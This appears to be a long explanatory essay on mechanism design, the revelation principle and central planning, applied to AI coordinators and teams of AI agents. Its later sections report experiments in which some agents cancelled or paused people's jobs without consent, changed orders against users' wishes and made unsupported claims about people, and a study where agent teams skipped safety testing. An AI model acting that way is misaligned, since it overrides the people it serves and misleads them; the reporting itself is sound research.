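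According to the revelation principle, even when people may lie, a trusted mediator can reproduce any equilibrium outcome of any institution with a plan under which everyone wants to report honestly and follow instructions. Suppose people in some market bluff and haggle until they reach an equilibrium. A mediator could instead ask everyone for their private information, work out how each would have bluffed and haggled, and carry out the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by behaving differently in the market, so the market would not have been in equilibrium.

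Economists can therefore find the limits of every possible market, auction or negotiation by examining only plans that give people reason to report honestly and do as they are asked. The same limits apply to an AI that depends on people's reports and cannot force them to act. Greater intelligence would only help it find the best plan within those limits.

The principle also has demanding assumptions. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the referee must stick to the plan even after learning everyone's information, and a coordinator that might break its word cannot count on honest reports. People must also be able to report what they know, which is often impossible with tacit knowledge (what people know from experience but can't fully express). And honesty may be only one of several equilibria, so the problem of equilibrium selection returns.

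According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), economists before 1970 generally thought that communities could not provide public projects efficiently, because people would understate what a project was worth to them to pay less. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves then found payments under which each person does best by reporting honestly, whatever others report. William Vickrey had found the basic idea earlier, so economists call them Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. In the simplest version, the project goes ahead if its total reported value exceeds its cost, and each person pays the cost minus the total value everyone else reported.

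Suppose three farmers, Ann, Ben and Carl, could drain their land with a ditch that costs 100.

| | Value of the ditch | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 100 − 70 = 30 | 20 |
| Ben | 40 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 20 |
| Carl | 30 | 100 − 90 = 10 | 20 |

The ditch is worth 120 in total, so digging it produces a surplus of 20. Each farmer's net gain is also 20, so each wants the ditch exactly when the group benefits from it. Carl cannot reduce his payment by lying, because it depends only on what Ann and Ben report. If he reported less than 10, the farmers would not dig, and he would lose his gain of 20. If the ditch were worth only 5 to him, he could get it dug by exaggerating its value, but he would pay 10 for it. If the farmers instead shared the cost in proportion to their reports, Carl would pay 25 when honest and about 12 if he claimed a value of only 12. If all three understated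 their values this way, their reports would not cover the cost and the ditch would not be dug.

The farmers' payments add up to only 60, so someone else must cover the other 40. Other versions of the rule can collect too much, and the Academy notes that sharing the excess among the participants would remove their reason to be honest. The rule also protects only against people who lie separately. If Ben and Carl each exaggerated by 10, each would pay 10 less, Ann would pay 20 less, and the shortfall would double to 80. An adviser serving several of the farmers could easily arrange this.

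Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found payments that balance the budget if people know the likely range of each other's values. But once they know what the project is worth to them, some people would rather stay out, so participation has to be compulsory. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that if everyone must agree, the chance of funding a public project falls towards zero as the group grows. The Academy suggests this may help explain why English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French villages, where these changes required unanimity.

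### One seller and one buyer

Private information can also prevent a trade between two people. In another of Myerson's examples, an object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner and either 20 or 100 to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A mediator might ask for both values and set a price halfway between them whenever the buyer's is higher. An honest owner with a value of 0 would then sell at either 10 or 50, making 30 on average. By claiming a value of 80, the same owner would sell at 90 half the time, making 45 on average.

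Under the plan with the smallest chance of missing a worthwhile trade, the mediator still has to call off some deals it knows are worth making, because otherwise people would have a reason to lie. If the owner reports a value of 0 and the buyer reports 100, they trade at 50. If the reports are 80 and 100, the price is 80, and if they are 0 and 20, the price is 20, but in both cases the mediator calls the deal off one time in six. This risk exactly cancels the advantage of lying, since an owner whose true value is 0 averages 33.33 either way.

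Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved the problem is general. They assumed that the buyer's and seller's values for the object are independent, that each value can fall anywhere in its range, and that the ranges overlap. If each person can refuse to take part and nobody outside subsidises the trade, no set of rules has an equilibrium in which they trade whenever the buyer values the object more. A seller who asks for slightly more than the object is worth to them loses only sales that were barely worth making, and gets a better price on the rest. Buyers have a similar reason to offer less than they would pay.

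Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that the best feasible rule makes the trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Since a positive gap of size $g$ has probability density $1 - g$, the expected gain is

$$\int_{1/4}^{1} g(1-g)\,dg = \frac{9}{64}.$$

Without private information, the integral would start at 0 and the gain would be 1/6. The best rule therefore captures about 84% of the possible gains, even though it misses nearly half of the worthwhile trades, because the trades it misses are those with the smallest gains.

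Two people can reach this limit without a mediator. Each names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a gain of 0.2. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments would secure every worthwhile trade by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value. But somebody would have to cover the difference, which equals the entire gain from the trade and is 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would work.

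The loss may be larger when values follow some other pattern. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best feasible rule always captures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases captures hardly more than that. Earlier research had shown only that the worst case was between 32% and 74%. Observing people's values could therefore at most double the gains from a trade between two people. It would add much less in a large market for ordinary goods, where each trader has little influence on the price and little reason to bluff. The Academy notes that with public goods the incentive problem often gets worse as more people take part.

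The limit also depends on who owns the object at the start. In Myerson's example, if the person whose value is 20 or 100 owned it instead, the mediator could propose a price of 50, and the two would make every worthwhile trade. In the example with values between 0 and 1, the Ohio State notes show that joint ownership solves the problem. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that value. Since neither person knows beforehand whether they will buy or sell, the temptations to exaggerate and to understate cancel out.

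All these results assume that people reason their way to an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) cites experiments in which people facing a new game seldom do. Many act as if the other side were choosing at random. If a buyer and a seller with values between 0 and 1 both did that when naming prices, they would trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2, and would get only half of the possible gains. Crawford finds that when a mediator can't tell how people reason, the best plan that keeps them honest is a fixed price that each can accept or refuse. A price of 1/2 captures 75% of the possible gains. A coordinator that has to rely on traders to reveal their values can improve on this by at most nine percentage points.

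### When the AI can observe or enforce

If an AI could observe people's values, perhaps from their messages, purchases and past decisions, it would not have to rely on people to report them truthfully, so the honesty constraint would disappear. The obedience constraint would disappear if the AI could monitor what people did and enforce its instructions. People could still refuse to take part unless the AI could compel them. Losing the ability to hide information, disobey or refuse would make people easier to coordinate, but it would also take away a protection.

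The table compares five arrangements for the seller and buyer with values between 0 and 1. Both can still refuse to trade. The broker seeks profit and controls the only way to trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that it makes the most money by allowing trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2.

| Arrangement | Total expected gain | Part that the traders keep |
|---|---|---|
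| Fixed price of 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Best rule with private values | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| Profit-seeking broker, private values | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| AI sees the values and serves the traders | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| AI sees the values and serves itself | 0.167 | 0 |

The self-serving AI makes every worthwhile trade, charging the buyer and paying the seller exactly what the object is worth to each of them. The broker would do the same if it could, but because the traders keep their information private, it has to leave them about half of the gains it creates. Privacy therefore protects traders from a self-serving coordinator, although they lose some gains to it when the coordinator is on their side.

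Two traders who already use the best feasible rule should let an AI see their values only if they are fairly sure of its objective. If the AI serves them with probability p and otherwise takes all the gains, they expect to keep p/6. This exceeds the 9/64 they expect under their current rule only if p is above 0.84, the share of the possible gains they already get. The same reasoning applies to any other distribution of values, and Liu and colleagues' result implies that the required probability is never below one half.

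Obedience constraints protect people in a similar way. A driver in the game of chicken can always swerve and get at least 2, so a driver won't follow advice that leaves them with less than 2 on average. A coordinator that controlled both cars could give both drivers 6, but it could also make them crash.

In Myerson's project, if an AI could observe the manager's conduct, even a manager with no savings would be worth hiring. The AI could pay for diligence directly, and the investors would keep the expected profit of 20. But the investors would have hired a manager with collateral of 50 even without the AI, and that manager would lose an expected gain of 10. Myerson also considers a manager who cannot refuse the job. Threatening to punish failure with something as bad for the manager as losing 120 would secure diligence without pay, and society would again gain 20. Myerson calls this a terrible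 solution because it means drafting an unwilling manager and threatening bodily harm.

Central control can make honesty easier, though it can also make exploitation easier. Myerson changes the example so that success depends on the manager's hidden talent instead of effort. If a single funder controls all capital and pays managers only for their time, an incompetent manager gains nothing by claiming to be talented. When investors compete to finance talented managers, the managers end up with the profits, so incompetent ones have a reason to pretend to be talented. Myerson concludes that private ownership encourages effort but can make honest communication harder, while collective ownership tends to do the opposite.

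### Mediating the choice of AI agents

People who send AI agents to bargain for them face these problems twice, because they also have to communicate with their own agents. Immorlica and colleagues give the example of an AI that maximises the user's stated preferences minus a penalty that its developer chose. The user may do better by misstating those preferences to offset the penalty, but can get a poor result when unsure what options the AI has. In another of their examples, an AI that aims to seem helpful gives only accurate information but does not benefit a rational user.

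Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening before the agents interact. They treat people's choices of models, prompts and tools as a game, and argue that a mediator should steer those choices towards better results for everyone involved. The mediator could ban some options, pay people to choose others, recommend combinations or control what information people get.

In one invented example, two parties to a contract negotiation each choose between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second party uses the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the mediator bans the tool, the first party's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second's falls to 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party might reasonably object to its small loss.

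They also tested the idea on data from bargaining between language models. Two users each picked one of 13 models, all now old, and the payoffs were averages over many bargaining situations. In the only equilibrium, one user chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both users to Google's Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11%, but only if the mediator also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, another equilibrium existed that was worse than having no mediator. Recommending pairs of models and giving users vouchers when both followed the recommendation raised the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a third of that gain.

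These results were calculated by assuming that users choose rationally, rather than observed in people responding to a mediator. The mediator also had a complete table of payoffs, whereas a real mediator would have to estimate payoffs for models that change every few months. A platform that sells models might prefer the restriction that brings it the most revenue, and limiting both sides to one company's models could make that company the adviser to both.

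Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that some markets correct themselves and that badly designed mediation can stifle innovation, so they want research into when intervention is justified. They also recognise that mediation can harm outsiders. They usually measure success by the sum of the participants' payoffs, so a mediator for the nine firms from the opening section would steer them towards the monopoly price, much as a shared pricing algorithm might. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest including outsiders in the model when the effects on them are significant.

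## Experiments with one AI for everyone and one AI for each person

Madmon and Tennenholtz calculated how much a mediator might help people who send AI agents to act for them. *Worse Together*, by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, measured the effect by giving the same group of people either one agent that served them all or a separate agent each. The experiments used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

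In every scenario, several people want more from a shared resource than it can provide. The researchers compared three arrangements. A coordinator is a single agent that receives everybody's requests. In a talking team, each person has their own agent, and the agents can message each other. A silent team is the same but without messages. The researchers ran each arrangement at least 20 times for most scenarios. They plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

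The table gives average results for two Claude models. The first two rows show the value of the agents' completed work as a percentage of the value of the best feasible plan. The clinic row shows how often the agents handled an urgent patient properly, and the last row shows how often a group honoured one member's special request.

| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 talking team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 talking team |
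|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Personal assistants | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

### A shared computing budget

In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers leave jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one scenario, Nadia has 40 jobs that will decide whether a product launches, Viktor has 10 for a paper, Omar has 40 routine checks, and Rosa has a large two-stage job that she says can wait until Friday. Together these jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million.

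All the jobs start automatically. If no agent stepped in, they would run side by side and use up the tokens about a third of the way through, so none would finish. Completing all of Nadia's jobs and half of Viktor's would take only 99 million tokens. The budget is like the overfished lake, except that unfinished work is worth nothing.

Averaged over the scenarios, Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best plan's value as a single coordinator, 30% as a team of agents that could talk to each other and 7% as a team that couldn't. The best plan was worth 3.3 times what the talking team achieved. This ratio isn't a true price of anarchy, because the agents were not at an equilibrium and the coordinator still had about half of the talking team's shortfall. Across all five models, the coordinator beat the talking team in 102 of 122 combinations of model and scenario.

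Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at some point, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so size may not be the only cause. The larger teams' lower scores were associated with late starts, low participation and especially using tokens on jobs that never finished.

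Other agents overstepped by cancelling or pausing people's jobs without consent. The OpenAI and Alibaba models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. A Claude model judged whether the owners had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. That makes sense when the budget covers only a third of the work, because some jobs have to stop. A coordinator also stops people's jobs, but the users have given it the authority to do so.

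The researchers then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Every version of the lead improved the teams' results, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

Leads helped even when they could only give advice. Their advice didn't have to satisfy the obedience constraints from the previous section, because the users had told their agents to go along with the lead's decisions. The comparison with the coordinator is also uneven, because the researchers told every lead to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but told the coordinator only to "Do your best for everyone." Better instructions might have improved the coordinator.

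### An agreed order of priority

The software setting has a similar conflict. Four people each want a fix added to a program before a release deadline, but their agents share one or two test machines, and there isn't time to test every fix. When either Claude model acted as coordinator, it handled the more valuable of any two merged fixes first at least 97% of the time. The teams did so less than half of the time.

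In the hardest of the three scenarios, the coordinator achieved 79% of the best plan's value with either model, while the talking team achieved 65% with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a lead without guidance lowered the team's scores to 38% and 44%. But when the researchers told every Opus 5 agent the release manager's order of priority, the team reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the least important fix, and then reached 95%. The figures for these two remedies come from only five runs each.

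So at least with Opus 5, the team could manage without a central decision-maker once its members agreed whose work came first. They had not worked out that ranking themselves, and the release manager had to supply it. In the opening section's terms, the agents needed a common objective more than common control.

### Urgent patients and group orders

In the clinic setting, urgent patients phone when no appointments are free. To succeed, an agent must move a routine patient, book the urgent patient before a deadline, and find the routine patient another time. Dennis Ashfold, for example, takes the blood thinner warfarin and has just started an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test today. In one version of the scenario, he explains this himself. In another, he phones only to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent while asking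 about her own inhaler.

When the facts were scattered like this, the talking teams did worse than the coordinator with each of the five models, by 8 to 36 percentage points. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap was 0.3 to 12 points. Missing information was only part of the problem. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed in the scattered version, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

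Messages could even make teams less successful. Across both versions of the scenarios, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and only about 70% with them. The agents without messages could still coordinate to some extent because they could see a shared calendar and each other's notes on patients.

The most effective remedy was a set of three instructions: not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day appointment, to act on information about a patient even if it comes from someone else, and to book the appointment before ending the call. Across all clinic scenarios, these instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5 teams improved from 65.3% to 91.8%, compared with 74.2% for their coordinator. The coordinator did not get these instructions, so the result doesn't prove that a well-instructed team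 beats a well-instructed coordinator. Also, the researchers had screened the scenarios to ensure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well in them, which probably made the coordinator's original lead look larger.

In the personal-assistant setting, a group places a joint food order or books a trip, and one member makes a special request. For example, Darius, who has coeliac disease, asks his colleagues not to spend their shared $92 on expensive gluten-free meals for him, because two plain side dishes will do. Teams that talked honoured such requests only about half as often as the coordinator did, and teams that didn't talk rarely honoured them.

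The agents nearly always passed the request on, but often too late. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it either already had the request or had been sent it by another agent. But that agent could see the request when it acted only 47–67% of the time. Agents received messages only at the start of their next turn, so an agent could place an order before seeing a request that had already been sent to it.

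In 65–77% of runs, agents also changed the order or booking against the person's wishes at least once. In more than half of the runs with the Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about someone, such as a preference the person had never expressed. The researchers did not establish that either behaviour caused the teams' poor results.

The researchers reran failed team attempts to test remedies. Trying again without changes succeeded 46% of the time with Opus 5 and 30% with Sonnet 5, and letting only a lead place the order did no better. Blocking the order in software until the agent had read its messages raised the success rates to 73% and 62%. House rules telling agents to consult each other were less effective. In a separate set of runs, these rules raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 44% to 58%, still far below the coordinator's 88%.

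These remedies differ by setting, and someone must be able to impose them. *Worse Together* points out that agents that meet in a shared workspace may have neither a lead nor common instructions.

### Teams whose agents share a goal

Conflicts between users can't explain all of these failures, because teams can also do badly when every agent has the same goal. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving each the same computing budget. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results ranged from 81% better to 70% worse.

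Teams did best at financial analysis, where different agents could study news, company filings and operations at the same time and a central agent could combine their findings. They did worst at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

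Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at a task more than about 45% of the time. The statistical pattern behind this threshold failed their stricter checks, although it correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on two further sets of tasks. The experiments also used models from 2025 and very short trials, so the threshold may differ for current agents.

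Dividing up a task can also change which goals a team favours. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

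With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But in the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's capability therefore didn't predict how much less safely it behaved in a team.

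The teams' sepsis programs were cheaper because they treated fewer patients. In effect, the teams put more weight on cost and less on patients' lives than a single agent did, even though both used the same model and had the same stated goals.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a danger they noticed outside their own part of the work. Statistically, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the gap in the news task less well.

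Having agents review each other's work and adding a group chat did not reliably help. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, worked better, as did having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Together, these two measures brought the teams close to single-agent results in nearly every case. Human organisations use similar measures, and neither requires one agent to make all the decisions.

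### More sophisticated agents and scarce resources

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that whether smarter agents coordinate better depends on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. In the experiment, seven simulated devices repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. If too many tried to use it at once, it overloaded. Each device ran a small, old language model, such as GPT-2, that forecast demand from recent rounds.

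The "intelligence" in the title refers to the sophistication of the population, not to more capable models. Johnson increased it by mixing different models, letting devices learn from rewards, and letting them form groups with similar devices. The simplest population overloaded the resource least when there was room for fewer than about half of the devices. When there was room for more than half, populations that combined different models with learning hardly ever overloaded it.

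However, the simplest population did well under scarcity largely because its designer had built the degree of scarcity into its rule. Each device tried to use the resource with a probability equal to the ratio of capacity to population. With one place for seven devices, this rule causes an overload in 26% of rounds, while the most sophisticated population caused an overload in 91.5% of rounds. With five places, the rule still causes an overload in 36% of rounds, while sophisticated devices almost never cause one. A planner who picked which devices could use the resource in each round would fill every place and never overload it.

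*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) compared larger models with smaller ones in a related experiment, where four agents competed for two places. Large models such as GPT-4 exceeded this capacity in 72.5% of rounds and small ones in 53.8%, whereas agents tossing coins would have done so in 31%. Size may not explain the whole difference between the large and small models, because they may also have been assigned different personalities. All of these models are now old, but newer ones can also coordinate badly. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, all five 2026 models left capacity idle even after learning that it was available.

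### A coordinator with nothing to gain

The coordinator in *Worse Together* had no jobs of its own to favour, no owner who wanted a profit, and instructions to serve everybody. The experiments therefore measure the coordination gain from a well-meaning coordinator, but not how likely a real one is to be well-meaning. If a bad coordinator would leave users with nothing, those sharing the computing budget should prefer an Opus 5 coordinator to a team whose members can talk to each other only if they are at least 47% sure the coordinator is well-meaning. For the software release, where the team did nearly as well as the coordinator, the threshold is 88%.

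The users were also unusually honest. Rosa volunteered that her job could wait until Friday, which let the coordinator put other people's work first. If she lost her place every time she admitted this, she would have a reason to call her next job urgent. That could not happen in the experiment, because each run covered a single night and the researchers had written the users' messages in advance.

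The experiments also did not compare central control with a market. Nobody owned a share of the computing budget, any agent could cancel anyone's jobs, and agents had no way to pay each other, so the teams faced much the same problem as boats on a lake without permits. If Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa had each owned 25 million tokens, Nadia could have finished 13 of her jobs without anyone's cooperation. She could then have bought Rosa's share and finished 14 more. Somebody would still have had to divide the tokens at the start, but no agent would have needed to judge whose work mattered most.

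## Dispersed knowledge and the case for local decisions

The coordinator in *Worse Together* could read everything it needed, because the researchers had written out every user's request in advance. In a real economy, much of the knowledge a coordinator needs is in people's heads. For about a century, economists have argued over whether a central planner could gather that knowledge or manage without it. Their dispute, the socialist calculation debate, concerned governments that owned all the factories, but its arguments apply to any sole decision-maker, including an AI.

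### Prices without a market

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, considered a state that owns all the means of production. Its citizens could still trade the consumer goods they received. If they exchanged one cigar for five cigarettes, officials would have to respect that rate when handing out tobacco. But nobody would buy or sell steel, machines or factories, so these would have no prices.

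Mises gave the example of a new railway. In a market economy, its builders can compare the money it will save on transport with the cost of building and maintaining it. Planners without prices for iron, coal, labour and machinery have no common unit in which to add them up, so they can't tell what people would have to give up for the railway, even if they know that people want it.

Mises allowed some exceptions. The head of a household can follow production from beginning to end and needs no money prices. State firms in a market economy can copy the methods of private firms and use market prices. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep the arrangements left by a market. An AI that took over a country's factories would inherit the last market prices, but they would soon be out of date.

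A planner with enough information can calculate a substitute for market prices. Suppose an economy has 100 tonnes of tin to divide between canners and solder makers. If canners use $x$ tonnes, the last tonne is worth $100 - x$ to them, and if solder makers use $y$ tonnes, the last is worth $80 - y$ to them. The best division gives canners 60 tonnes and solder makers 40, because the last tonne is then worth 40 in either use. Economists call this value the shadow price of tin. The planner can use it to calculate the cost of the tin in any project, such as a railway.

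To calculate the shadow price this way, the planner has to know what tin is worth to every user. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, proposed a way to set prices without this knowledge in 1936, and Abba Lerner made a similar argument. In Lange's scheme, a central board announces a price for each input. Managers of state firms then choose the cheapest methods and expand production until another unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers the price of anything in surplus.

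Suppose the supply of tin falls to 80 tonnes. At the old price of 40, users ask for 100 tonnes. If the board raises the price by 1 for every 4 tonnes of shortage, the price rises to 45, then 47.5, and approaches 50. At that price, canners take 50 tonnes and solder makers take 30. The board reaches this division, which is the best one for the smaller supply, without having to learn what anyone does with the tin.

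If the board instead raises the price by 1 for every tonne of shortage, the price jumps to 60, demand drops to 60 tonnes, the price falls back to 40, and the cycle repeats forever. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange acknowledged that the 1936 proposal had simply assumed that prices would settle. Real markets have the same problem, and Lange blamed it for some business cycles.

Hayek's reply to Lange was mainly about managers. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek thought the state would need many inspectors to stop managers from cheating and to check whether another method would have been cheaper. A private owner who overlooks a cheaper method loses money even if no inspector notices.

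### Computing, collecting and discovering

A central planner has to compute a plan, collect the facts that go into it, and discover useful things that nobody knows yet. AI makes the computing much easier and the collecting somewhat easier, but it's less clear how much central control would help with discovery.

Part of the computing is to work out how much of everything an economy must make to deliver what people want. Suppose each tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and each tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. To deliver 90 tonnes of steel to final users, the economy must make 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal, because coal mining uses up the other 10 tonnes of steel. For many goods, the same calculation is

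$$x = Ax + d, \qquad x = (I - A)^{-1}d,$$

where $d$ lists the amounts that final users want, $x$ lists the total amounts to produce, and the matrix $A$ records how much of each good goes into making each other good. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s.

Yuri Maltsev, in a foreword to Mises's essay, retells a joke in which the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko said that even planners with computers would need 30,000 years to finish a complete and consistent plan for a single year. By 1967 Lange thought computers had answered the objection that a planner would have too many equations to solve. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, solved a version of Leontief's equations with 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, and concluded that computation is not what limits planning. But real economies have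 millions of products, and all-or-nothing choices, such as which railways to build, are much harder to compute than Leontief's equations.

A planner must also collect the facts, and Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that they are never all "given" to a single mind. A committee of experts may be able to handle scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows which machine is idle and whose skills are underused.

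Such knowledge disappears from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. It also goes out of date quickly. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on it must be left to the "man on the spot", who then needs to know only a little about the rest of the economy. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and its users cut back, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin.

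Hayek was writing about officials who relied on reports and tables. A central AI could read every delivery note and sensor without first reducing them to averages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer loved peppermint ice cream, whereas Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from its checkout data. AI can also learn tacit knowledge from the transcripts and eye movements of skilled workers, and find patterns, such as signs of fraud, that no person could have listed. However, these methods work only on behaviour the system can observe, and people who know that their records will affect how they are treated have a reason to distort them.

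Discovery would remain difficult even if the planner had every existing record. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the translation of a 1968 lecture, Hayek observes that nobody would hold a race or a poetry competition if they already knew who would win. Market competition similarly reveals which goods are worth making and who can make them most cheaply. Much of the relevant skill is the ability to spot opportunities, and people can't describe that ability to a government agency in advance.

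Hayek conceded that an economy would produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were fed into one computer, but he thought it unfair to hold markets to that standard because nobody knew how to do this. He also accepted that nobody can measure how well competition works where it is most useful, because nobody knows what it has failed to find. The only test is to compare whole societies that rely on competition to different degrees. This makes the argument hard to refute and hard to apply to an AI without historical precedent.

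A sole decision-maker could also experiment, for example by opening a thousand cafés with different menus and copying the best. But it would have no rivals willing to bet their own money on ideas it had rejected, as firms in a market do. Lange thought markets were poor guides to large investments, because investment changes the conditions that current prices reflect. The television industry, for example, created the demand for television sets. Lange wanted planners to calculate shadow prices for the future, which would partly replace the missing markets that weaken the first welfare theorem.

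Central advice might even reduce the supply of discoveries. People who study a problem to make their own decisions also add to what everyone knows, but AI agents give them less reason to study it. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) explains this effect, summarising a model from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In the model, if the AI's recommendations are accurate enough and people readily cut back on learning in response, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though everyone still gets high-quality personal advice. People can therefore be better off with moderately accurate advice than with very accurate advice. Better ways of pooling what people discover always help. The danger would be smaller if AI systems made enough discoveries to replace those that people stopped making.

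### Headquarters and two managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn Hayek's argument into a model of a firm and ask what changes when AI can extract local knowledge. A headquarters works with two managers who each run a café. The three first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then invests effort, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, because nobody can foresee everything the contract should cover. Finally, the three produce together and bargain over the proceeds.

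Headquarters and the two managers split the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. There are six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what they can produce alone, because the managers can't cooperate without headquarters. In one order the manager joins when only headquarters is there, and in two the manager joins last.

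A manager deciding whether to make a little more effort therefore expects to receive

$$\tfrac13 V_{\text{all}} + \tfrac16 V_{\text{with HQ}} + \tfrac12 V_{\text{alone}},$$

where each $V$ is the extra value that the effort creates in that situation. The manager bears the full cost of the effort but gets only part of the benefit, and so makes too little of it. The same is true of headquarters. An ownership arrangement that gives all three more reason to invest therefore raises their total surplus.

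Let $v$ be the extra value that a manager's effort creates with headquarters and one café. The coordination multiplier λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more that effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy α, between 0 and 1, is the share of $v$ that managers can realise alone if they own their cafés.

If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager alone has nothing to work with, so the last term is zero, but the middle term becomes $λv/6$. If the managers own their cafés, the last two terms are $v/6 + αv/2$. The first term is the same either way, because all three together have both cafés whoever owns them. Central ownership therefore gives managers stronger incentives if

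$$\frac{\lambda v}{6} > \frac{v}{6} + \frac{\alpha v}{2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. The condition isn't necessary, because headquarters' investment may matter so much that central ownership is better even with a smaller λ.

The analysis so far assumes that headquarters could run a café without its manager. Now suppose a café is worthless without knowledge of its neighbourhood, which only its manager can hold. If headquarters owns both cafés but works with only one manager, the other café adds nothing, so the middle term shrinks from $λv/6$ to $v/6$. Headquarters also loses its extra incentive from ownership, because it can't produce anything alone. Managers who own their cafés can still run them independently. Local ownership is then better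 however large λ is.

Suppose λ = 2, α = 0.2, and an hour spent learning local tastes is worth 60 with headquarters and one café. The table shows the part of the manager's reward for that hour that depends on ownership.

| Who owns the cafés | Headquarters can acquire the local knowledge | Only the manager can hold it |
|---|---|---|
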